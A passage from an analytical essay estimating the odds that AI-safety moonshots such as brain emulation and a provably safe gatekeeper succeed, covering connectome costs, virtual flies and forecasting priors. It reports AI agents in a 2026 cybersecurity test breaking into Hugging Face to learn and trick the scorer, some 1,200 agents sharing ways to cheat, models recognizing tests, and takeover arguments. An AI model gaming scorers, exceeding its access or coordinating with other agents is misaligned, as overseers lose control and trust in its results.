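Two more attempts, Nemaload and OpenWorm, began around 2011. Dalrymple, who ran Nemaload, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Nemaload ended in 2013. OpenWorm, a collaboration open to volunteers, is still running. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't sense the results of its own movements. It also can't learn or find food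 by smell.

BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024 and builds on OpenWorm, feeds the body's movements back to the neurons. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital copy of the worm's nervous system.

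The worm's wiring map leaves out a lot about how signals travel. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that can affect cells the neurons aren't connected to. The worm's genes code for more than 300 of these, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them.

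As many as 40 to 50 percent of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 map combined data from five animals, and modellers usually add activity recordings from other worms, so the resulting model may not match any individual worm.

Some researchers have tried to predict the worm's brain activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks' predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A network that could do this would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

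OpenWorm's defenders can fairly say that nobody has made a well-funded attempt to simulate the worm. Researchers couldn't control its neurons with light until 2005, and tracking neurons in a moving worm is still hard. OpenWorm's slow progress is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is intractable. The Human Brain Project was well funded, but it attempted something vastly harder. Still, every program that set out to simulate a whole nervous system has so far missed that goal, and their leaders were usually too optimistic about how long it would take.

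### What a map costs

The mapping record is much better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Two newer maps each cover a single fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Its researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive, which is still very rare.

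Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, after adjusting for inflation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons in a brain gives a rough cost for mapping the whole brain.

| Price per neuron | Fly | Mouse | Human |
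|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

Between 1986 and 2025 the price halved about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months. The price of genome sequencing fell even faster after laboratories adopted new machines, so this is possible, but it would require a similar change in methods. Neurons are also less uniform than DNA bases. A mouse's brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so there is about 20 times as much tissue to image per neuron.

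The largest expense has been proofreading. Software traces each neuron through thousands of images, and people then correct places where it has split one neuron or merged two. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the proofreading for the first version of the FlyWire map at 33 person-years, or about 25 minutes per neuron. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that a mouse brain might take around 100,000 person-years, or 2.5 hours per neuron. If a year of a proofreader's time costs $100,000, proofreading the mouse brain would cost $10 billion. Wellcome recommended a 10 to 15 year timeline for mapping the mouse brain and said that manual proofreading had to be reduced.

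The cost of proofreading has already started to fall. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds. For volumes of about a cubic millimetre, this makes proofreading roughly as expensive as imaging. If labour also fell tenfold, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take 10,000 person-years and cost about $1 billion. The saving could be smaller, because the remaining errors may be the hardest to fix. Nobody has yet tried these methods on a whole mouse brain, and in the best human sample, also a cubic millimetre, people had fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

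### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards some banana, stopped to clean itself, and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

Eon started with a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, Eon's program fed the model information from the virtual senses, read the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and passed these commands to controllers that could already make the body walk and groom. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affected the body. It also conceded that the visual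 activity in the video was somewhat "decorative", and that the work did not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a simple script could have produced much the same video by making the virtual fly groom when dusty, feed when it tasted sugar, and otherwise walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. Realistic movement doesn't require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to imitate real flies.

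Andregg replied that uploading comes in different levels. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, asked for careful definitions and agreed ways to measure success. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That would be well ahead of Wellcome's timeline for mapping a mouse brain.

In September, after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, people posted more demonstrations, in which the fly's brain appeared to play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had trained on a single track, made little use of vision and failed on other tracks.

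The most informative test so far came in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 cells from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training the network. They put it in a virtual body and counted how many of 32 odour sources it reached across nine walled arenas.

| Version | Sources reached |
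|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk | 7% |
| Recorded movements replayed from a rotated start, without the senses | 2% |

The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells. The comparison with shuffled wiring is an advance over Eon's video because it shows that the particular connections matter. But the researchers wrote the steering rule, which compared the odour on the left and right. The connectome mainly determined how strongly the fly responded and whether it moved towards the odour or away from it. In a separate arena, flies without a mushroom body never reached any of three sources, but they reached all three every time when the researchers replaced the missing signal with a constant. The wiring was therefore needed in this setup only to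 supply a value that a constant could replace.

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, using criteria they had written down in advance. Seven passed. One was the pathway from tasting sugar to feeding, which Shiu's team had used to set the strength of all the model's connections, so that pass is weaker evidence than the others. Another pathway, for the escape jump, failed at its last step because the real fly uses an electrical connection that the map doesn't show. The pathway worked once the researchers added that connection by hand.

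The simulated sense of smell was also wrong at first. An odour activated 68 percent of the main cells in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour, but it learned just as well if the punishment signal came when no odour was present. The researchers fixed both problems by weakening one class of connections to 15 percent of its original strength. They knew what to fix because biologists had already measured real flies. A team emulating a person would have far fewer measurements to compare with its model.

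### A genome project or a medical campaign?

Supporters of emulation can compare it to the Human Genome Project. The price of mapping a neuron is falling, laboratories have practised on small animals, and AI is removing the most expensive manual work. The models are improving too. Shiu's team adjusted only one number in its model, yet experiments confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons control feeding and grooming. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade and that such a project would probably cost a few hundred million dollars at most. The report was written by people who want more funding for the field, but its estimate is specific enough for others to check.

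The search for an HIV vaccine or a cure for cancer is the less encouraging comparison, because researchers didn't know what they needed to understand. Zanichelli and colleagues list electrical connections, neuropeptides, particular proteins and glia among the details that might matter for emulation. The remaining work may resemble genome sequencing if a few measurements explain most of the difference between a map and a working brain, but researchers could spend decades finding the relevant details if these differ for each new circuit.

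At present, the genome project is the better guide to mapping, and the medical campaigns are the better guide to modelling. One experiment could change that:

1. Researchers study many zebrafish larvae and work out general rules for predicting how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. They then fix the rules.
2. Another group records a new larva's brain while switching neurons on and off, then maps the same brain. It gives the modellers the map but keeps the recordings secret.
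3. The modellers predict the recordings and the animal's behaviour.
4. Judges compare the predictions with repeat recordings of that larva, with a model built from a different larva, and with a model whose wiring has been shuffled.

If the predictions were about as accurate as a repeat recording, and better than those from the other larva's model, the map would contain most of what matters about that individual. The researchers should then try the same rules on another species, such as the mouse, with little or no adjustment. This test matters for human uploads because nobody can record most of a person's neurons and tune a model to match. If the rules worked in both species, emulation would start to look like the genome project, and forecasters could estimate its finishing date partly from the cost of mapping. The medical comparison would be much stronger if the rules failed in each new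 animal for a different reason.

No laboratory can run the whole experiment yet, because nobody has recorded enough of a larva's brain in enough detail. Until a laboratory does, cheaper mapping should raise a forecaster's estimate of the odds of a complete mouse connectome much more than of a human upload.

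## Where alignment differs from earlier research programs

Advanced AI systems can change while researchers work on them, unlike a software kernel or a preserved brain. This and other differences could make the success rates of earlier programs a poor guide for alignment. Most of these differences affect provable safety more than whole-brain emulation, since a preserved brain can't react to the people mapping it, but both kinds of moonshot face the same deadline.

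### A subject that keeps changing

Uranium had the same properties in 1945 as in 1938, whereas AI developers replace their systems within months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, and by July 2026 it was running agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. A safety method that works on one system may fail on the next. A method with a 90 percent chance of surviving each replacement would have a 43 percent chance of surviving eight. If the chance per replacement were 98 percent, the chance of surviving all eight would be 85 percent.

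HIV also changes quickly, yet three drugs together can control it because they block enzymes the virus needs. A safety method could depend only on features that successive AI systems share. Developers also choose what to change in an AI system, which nobody can do with a virus. Rapid change in AI systems therefore lowers the odds most for methods designed around one kind of system. The odds should fall much less for a gatekeeper that checks every proposed action, whatever network proposed it.

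### A subject that reacts to tests

Unlike DNA being sequenced, an AI system may behave differently because someone is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

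A system can also behave well because it recognizes a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick the test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people scored 92 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Medical researchers have a similar problem, since patients may feel better because they know they are being treated. Blind trials mostly solve it, and AI testers can try to do the same by making tests look more like ordinary use. Testers can also read the reasoning that many systems write down as they work. The investigators did this and found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a system may not write down everything that affects its actions, and a more capable one will probably be better at spotting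 a test. This difference lowers the odds of success, and it probably matters more as AI improves.

### Success that nobody can confirm

Everyone at the first atomic test could tell that the bomb had worked, but good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence that an AI system is safe. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. At that rate, a system that takes a million actions a day could still fail 300 times a day. The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and nobody can safely arrange a test in which an AI has a real opportunity to seize power.

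OpenAI created its Superalignment team to solve the alignment of AI far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI set a deadline but didn't specify a test for success, and members of that community disagree about most of the relevant questions.

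Engineers and regulators approve bridges and drugs on indirect evidence. OpenAI also planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them, which would give an error rate for those methods. The planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, but the test would still be better than no measurement. When success is hard to confirm, a safety method is about as likely to work, but people are less likely to know in time to rely on it, and a developer could wrongly believe that a method had worked.

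### One attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known argument against expecting alignment to go like other research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to defeat them. Once an AI is strong enough, a failure could kill everyone. Developers therefore have to find their method before that point and then use it in conditions they could not test beforehand.

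On this view, slow progress doesn't remove the problem. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says that continuous movement between the two conditions "does not change the need to generalize across them". Yudkowsky had earlier made the same case in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He thought a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably contain simple methods that worked, so he wasn't calling the problem impossible.

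Losing the chance to try again can greatly reduce the odds of success. In the illustrative figures for the Manhattan Project's five production methods, having one attempt instead of five cuts the chance from 83 to 30 percent. The Soviet Moon rocket failed four times, and no vehicle finished the first desert race for driverless vehicles, but those failures cost money and left people free to try again.

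Critics reply that developers can do most of the learning on weaker systems, because each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers can find and fix faults as they go, and use the systems they already trust to check the next one. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that trustworthy AI of about human ability could finish the remaining alignment work. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* points out that even people who predict a takeover mostly want to pause AI research only until certain conditions are met, so they must think that some amount of preparation would be enough.

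Some difficult projects have worked on the first attempt. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon, the implosion bomb exploded in its first test, and the James Webb telescope unfolded correctly in space, too far away for anyone to repair it. In each case, engineers understood the physics and could rehearse most of the steps. Apollo 10, for example, flew to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface two months before the landing. The National Ignition Facility is a counterexample, because its fuel pellets behaved differently from the computer models once the lasers reached full power.

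The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well work on weaker AIs prepares developers to align superhuman ones. Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven because it depends on questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, including how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. But the critics also rely on an unproven assumption, that developers will learn from the failures of weaker AIs. Developers have to investigate those failures first, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and find out what in training caused them.

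The lack of a second attempt probably justifies a larger reduction in the estimated odds of the full gatekeeper than any other difference does. It justifies almost no reduction for a verified firewall, since engineers can repair a firewall after an attacker gets through.

### A rival that sets the deadline

Earlier programs had rivals too. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, and Celera raced the public genome project. An alignment program is racing against AI development, often inside the same company, and losing that race would be far worse. The genome sequence, for example, would still have been useful if it had been finished in 2008.

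Nobody knows when the deadline is. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports a late 2023 poll in which most MIRI researchers estimated when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, while one person said 52. Nine years is less time than the average nuclear weapons program since 1970 needed, while 52 years is about as long as fusion researchers had before they were three decades behind Bhabha's forecast.

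Governments could postpone the deadline by restricting AI development. MIRI has made this its main aim, although its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the same update that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us". The deadline lowers a moonshot's chance of succeeding in time without changing its chance of succeeding eventually. Forecasters who expect a later deadline should therefore lower their estimates less.

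### What makes alignment easier

Some of the differences favour alignment. Many experiments on AI take hours or days, whereas a vaccine trial takes years, so a team can test and discard far more ideas. The advantage shrinks for experiments on the largest systems, because these need a lot of computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team completed a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Fortune that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

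Researchers can also make exact copies of an AI system. Even worms of the same age and sex differ in their wiring, and drug trials need thousands of patients partly because people vary so much. AI researchers can run a thousand copies of one model, change a single thing in half of them, and attribute any consistent difference in the results to that change. If an experiment goes wrong, they can go back to a saved copy. But copying also spreads faults, and systems this similar make poor checks on one another. About 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat before and during the Hugging Face attack, and 700 of them joined it.

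Researchers with access to an AI system can also inspect its insides, reading every number in the neural network and recording every artificial neuron as it runs. Neuroscientists can't do that for any animal, and would probably consider most of their problem solved if they could. But decades with a complete map of the worm's wiring haven't produced a working emulation, and AI researchers still can't reliably predict the behaviour of systems for which they have complete data. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares and colleagues expected that a very capable system built on principles like those of current AI would be too opaque to align in practice. Better tools may prove them wrong, and alignment researchers can already take the measurements those tools would need.

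The last advantage, and potentially the largest, is that AI can do some of the research, as it already has in mathematics and in the proofs for Signal's encryption. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no such help from the material they studied. A program that needs 10,000 years of researchers' time might be feasible in ten years if AI did most of the work.

AI assistance may not improve alignment's odds, for two reasons. First, people have to check the results, and safety experiments are harder to check than proofs, which a computer can verify. A misaligned assistant could spoil an experiment with a change as small as reversing a sign. Second, AI also speeds up its own development. If alignment needs 20 more years and dangerous AI needs 10, making both kinds of research five times faster cuts those times to four years and two, so dangerous AI still arrives first. AI assistance improves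 the odds only if it helps safety research more, or if developers devote more of it to safety.

The favourable differences should raise the odds for narrow technical goals that people can check, such as a verified firewall. They should help less with a general guarantee, because an AI may recognize when it is being tested and the first attempt has to work.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Several people have proposed a crash program for alignment, usually assuming that alignment resembles the problems such programs have solved. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the government to bring the leading AI companies together, build secure data centres and make the companies collaborate on safety research. That plan would work best if the companies already had the right people and roughly the right ideas, and mainly lacked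 coordination and security.

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) asked for an effort to match "the gravity of the challenge" and thought it plausible that there were 300 full-time technical safety researchers. He explicitly assumed that alignment is a solvable machine learning problem on which people can do "real science" as models improve. OpenAI's announcement of Superalignment, to which Aschenbrenner contributed, used similar language. A commenter on his piece doubted both that the promising approach was close to ordinary machine learning research and that money and talent could solve the problem.

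MIRI's researchers have long made a stronger version of this objection. They compare working on alignment to trying to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's mechanics. Sol Spiegelman used nearly the same comparison against the War on Cancer in 1971, and he was right about the missing science. In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo program and the mathematical problem P versus NP in between, in increasing order of difficulty. A crash program makes most sense if alignment is about as hard as Apollo. It would be unnecessary if alignment is easy, and near the hard end of the scale it would pay thousands of people to work before anyone knew what they should do.

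Using the track record also assumes that the program has enough time. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* supports some alignment research because a string of breakthroughs is possible, but considers success in time to control vastly superhuman AI too unlikely to rely on. Calling for a Manhattan Project therefore doesn't itself raise the odds. A forecaster should ask whether its supporters have the kind of evidence for their central principle that physicists had for theirs before the government spent most of its money on the bomb.

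### Alignment's own ambitious programs

The most similar past cases are earlier attempts to solve alignment. Two of these had ambitious goals and have ended. (ARIA's program is still running, with a different target.)

In 2017, MIRI began a research program to find an entirely new foundation for AI that would be transparent and possible to align from the start. Most modern AI instead comes from gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors. MIRI's researchers built software to test their ideas but kept the technical details private. In 2018 they wrote that none of them expected the research "to die soon", and some hoped it would eventually lead to a way to address every basic problem in alignment.

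Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He was unsure whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. The work was also going too slowly for a field with a deadline. Because MIRI kept the research private, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, though each has a different implication for the next attempt. Failure due to poor execution might be little evidence about the problem itself, while failure due to a flawed theory would count only against similar theories.

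MIRI's total budget was also small, at slightly over $7.4 million in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares have since concluded that people at their current level of ability shouldn't attempt technical alignment. They would rather pursue another moonshot first, enhancing human intelligence (for example by uploading), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan to first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

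The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the rest of the roughly 25-person team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled for compute. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams.

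Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six anonymous sources who said the Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI didn't comment on the article. One source said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20 percent or 5 percent each year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share might have shrunk quickly. If OpenAI's total compute had doubled each year, a fixed amount equal to 5 percent of the total in the first year would have been about 0.6 percent by the fourth.

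Most sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence when Altman returned. But one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Either way, the team depended heavily on one leader's standing in the company, whereas the Human Genome Project kept making progress for nearly a year without a permanent director.

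Neither program reached its goal, but two failures can't establish a low success rate. Two failures in a row would happen 25 percent of the time if such programs succeeded half the time, and 81 percent of the time if they succeeded 10 percent of the time. The evidence so far favours the lower rate by a factor of only about three, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 84 percent.

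The two cases may also be less informative than they look. Superalignment used less than a quarter of its planned time, so its end is better evidence about whether a company will keep funding a safety program than about whether anyone can solve the problem. MIRI's program had steadier support from its leaders and is better evidence about the research, but only about one unusual approach. People also remember both programs because the organizations announced them. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee described an ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The dates don't match the program that began in 2017, so this push may be a third failure that a list of well-known programs would omit.

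## Turning the records into probabilities

MIRI's research program and OpenAI's Superalignment team are two attempts with no successes, but a third attempt could still succeed. A forecaster needs one rule for turning small counts into probabilities and another for goals that nobody has ever reached.

### Programs that somebody counted

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession:

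P(next attempt succeeds) = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

The rule can be derived by picturing a marker dropped at random on a line. The marker's distance from the left end, as a share of the line's length, is the unknown success rate, so every rate from 0 to 100 percent starts out equally likely. Each program is a ball dropped at random on the same line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the marker. After *n* programs, the marker and balls divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps. Given only the order of the marker and balls, the next ball is equally likely to land in any gap. If *s* programs have succeeded, *s* + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the marker, so the next program has a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

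Of the 18 DARPA programs from 1991, 12 succeeded, which the rule converts to 13/20, or 65 percent. Five of the nine that weren't insertions or consortia succeeded, which gives 6/11, or 55 percent. None of the 18 was disruptive, which gives 1/20, or 5 percent.

The rule barely changes the first two rates, but it gives 25 percent for the two alignment programs. Most of that figure comes from the rule's assumption that an attempt has an even chance of success before any evidence is considered. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary DARPA program but absurd for a human upload.

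### Goals that nobody has reached

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), faced the same problem in estimating when AGI would arrive. He first treated each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as one failed attempt. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. Counting each month as an attempt would raise the ten-year figure to 99 percent.

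Davidson's solution was to replace the even chance with a first-trial probability, *p*, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. After *m* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (*m* + 1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. To get the chance for a longer period, start with the chance that one more year fails after *k* failures:

(*k* + 1/*p* − 1) / (*k* + 1/*p*).

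Multiply these fractions together for the next *n* years. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, so the chance that every year fails is

(*m* + 1/*p* − 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within *n* years:

*n* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

The odds of success are therefore *n* to (*m* + 1/*p* − 1). If *m* is 0 and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of success reaches 50 percent after 299 years.

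### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson based the number mainly on a list of scientific successes in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Biologists took about thirty years to get from not knowing that DNA carried genetic information to understanding how it makes proteins. Steam engines took 148 years to go from the first commercial model to supplying 80 percent of American power. The average for the list was 78 years, which suggested a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

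The list contains no failures, so Davidson divided the lower figure by three to correct for selection bias. For a fresh start, dividing *p* by three also divides the odds of success by about three. That would be the right correction if successes were three times as likely as failures to get onto such a list. The factor of three is a judgment, because nobody can check that ratio from a list without failures. The reduced figure gives a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years of effort, which Davidson thought roughly right for a conservative estimate.

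The 78-year average also depends on the endpoint chosen for each entry. The entry for solar power runs from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when panels supplied 2.6 percent of the world's electricity. Ending it at the first practical panel would give a much shorter time, and ending it when solar power overtakes coal would give a longer one.

Davidson compared the result with other classes. He got about 1/170 from mathematical conjectures and less than 1/130 from the rarity of inventions as important as the Industrial Revolution. He also imagined giving the same probability to every ambitious technology that scientists are pursuing. For ten fields starting fresh, the formula would predict 1.7 successes in ten years at 1/50 and 0.3 at 1/300. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 from ten such efforts, which favours 1/300, though he put little weight on this check. His preferred range was 1/1,000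 to 1/100.

### Objections to the method

A research group's explanation of the method, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), points out that it leans very heavily on the first-trial probability, which depends on a subjective choice of reference classes. The explanation also calls it dubious to assume that every year has the same underlying chance of success. (It gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that was his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each year counts as one attempt.)

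Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic, but replies that the inputs matter far more than the form of the mathematics. In his tests, more realistic models changed the AGI estimate by less than a factor of two. That reply works for a field that is several decades old, but it is much weaker for one that is just starting. Suppose a gatekeeper needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of both within a century is about 25 percent, the same as for a single goal at 1/300. But the chance of both within ten years is

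(10/109)² = 0.8 percent,

compared with 3 percent for the single goal. The simple formula makes the first year the most promising one, although a difficult program almost never succeeds in its first year.

The method also leaves out evidence about how close a field is to its goal. Davidson did this deliberately because he wanted a starting point to update with other evidence, so his 2021 figures are not current forecasts of AGI. Epoch AI notes that the method makes little sense when people can measure what fraction of the work is done, as the genome project's managers could by 1998.

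Moonshots may not belong in Davidson's main reference class, which consists of technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and that a large share of experts expect to be possible eventually. Experts have no such agreement about a gatekeeper for general AI, and brain emulation is still a very small field. The formula counts only years of sustained effort, so a forecaster who expects funding to stop should enter fewer years.

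### First estimates for the two full goals

ARIA's provable-safety program began in 2024, so the gatekeeper can start with no failed years (*m* = 0). Ten years is slightly longer than the full claim allows. For a human upload, a natural starting point is 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole-brain emulation, which gives 18 failed years. Fifteen more years would end in 2041, just after the deadline in the full claim.

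| First-trial probability | Gatekeeper within 10 years | Human upload within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 10/309 = 3% | 15/332 = 5% |
| 1/100 | 10/109 = 9% | 15/132 = 11% |
| 1/50 | 10/59 = 17% | 15/82 = 18% |

The upload's figures are higher only because it has five more years. Over ten years, its chance at 1/100 would be 8 percent. For comparison, Bergal found a half-life of about a century for mathematical conjectures, which gives a 7 percent chance of resolving one in ten years.

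The rest of these estimates start from the middle row, 1/100. That is a judgment, and a generous one, since 1/100 is at the top of Davidson's preferred range. They don't start from 1/300 because that figure already includes a reduction for difficulty, and a forecaster who lowered it again because the goal looked hard might count the same difficulty twice.

### Scoring the goals

The table below scores the full goals and their modest versions (the verified firewall and the model of a single worm) on the eight-question checklist. The scores are one scorer's judgments, so a supporter and a critic should each redo them.

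| Question | Gatekeeper | Human upload | Firewall | Worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it solve the problem by itself? | ½: only where companies adopt it | ½: uploads must still do the safety research | 1: it blocks forbidden traffic | 1: prediction is the whole goal |
| Could a hostile judge tell? | ½: attackers may miss a flaw | 1: sealed answers | 1: proof and attack tests | 1: held-back recordings |
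| Does a working version exist? | ½: proof checkers but no adequate world model | 0: no emulation of any animal | 1: verified kernels and cryptography | ½: models of single behaviours |
| Has it happened on a small scale? | 0: no | ½: brains but no copies | 1: DARPA's verified helicopter software | ½: worms but no copies |
| Do failures show quickly? | ½: in proofs, but not in models of people | 0: mapping a brain takes years | 1: eight-week cycles | ½: recording is quick, mapping slower |
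| Would enough units finish it? | 0: proofs don't add up to a world model | ½: neurons, for the map only | ½: verified parts, if the specification is right | ½: neurons, but not their chemistry |
| Are there several approaches and someone to stop the bad ones? | ½: several teams, but ARIA cut the applications | ½: several methods, nobody in charge | ½: several teams planned | ½: several groups, nobody in charge |
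| Is there lasting money or a paying user? | 0: ARIA cancelled the main funding | 0: the largest programs have closed | ½: money until 2027 | 0: little money so far |
| **Total (of 8)** | **2½** | **3** | **6½** | **4½** |

### Adjusting the odds

To use a score, the forecaster has to turn it into a likelihood ratio. Suppose 30 percent of the programs that eventually succeed score 3 or less at the start, compared with 60 percent of those that eventually fail. A score of 3 or less would then have a ratio of 0.3/0.6, or 1/2. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ratio is a judgment. It is deliberately mild because the evidence behind the checklist is weak.

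For the gatekeeper, 9 percent is odds of 10 to 99. Multiplying those odds by a ratio of 1/2 gives 5 to 99, or about 5 percent. For the upload, 11 percent is odds of 15 to 117, and the same ratio gives 7.5 to 117, or about 6 percent.

A forecaster can multiply by further ratios, as long as each reflects separate evidence. The lack of a second attempt might justify another ratio of 1/2 for the gatekeeper, while AI's growing ability to write proofs might justify a ratio of 2. These cancel out, leaving the gatekeeper at 5 percent. Someone who thinks AI will also write good world models should use a ratio larger than 2.

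### Checking by multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the odds is to list the steps a program has to complete and multiply their chances of success. Each chance below is a judgment and assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Gatekeeper by the end of 2035 | Chance | Human upload by the end of 2040 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write a true and useful world model that includes the grid's operators | 20% | A laboratory maps a whole human brain in enough detail | 10% |
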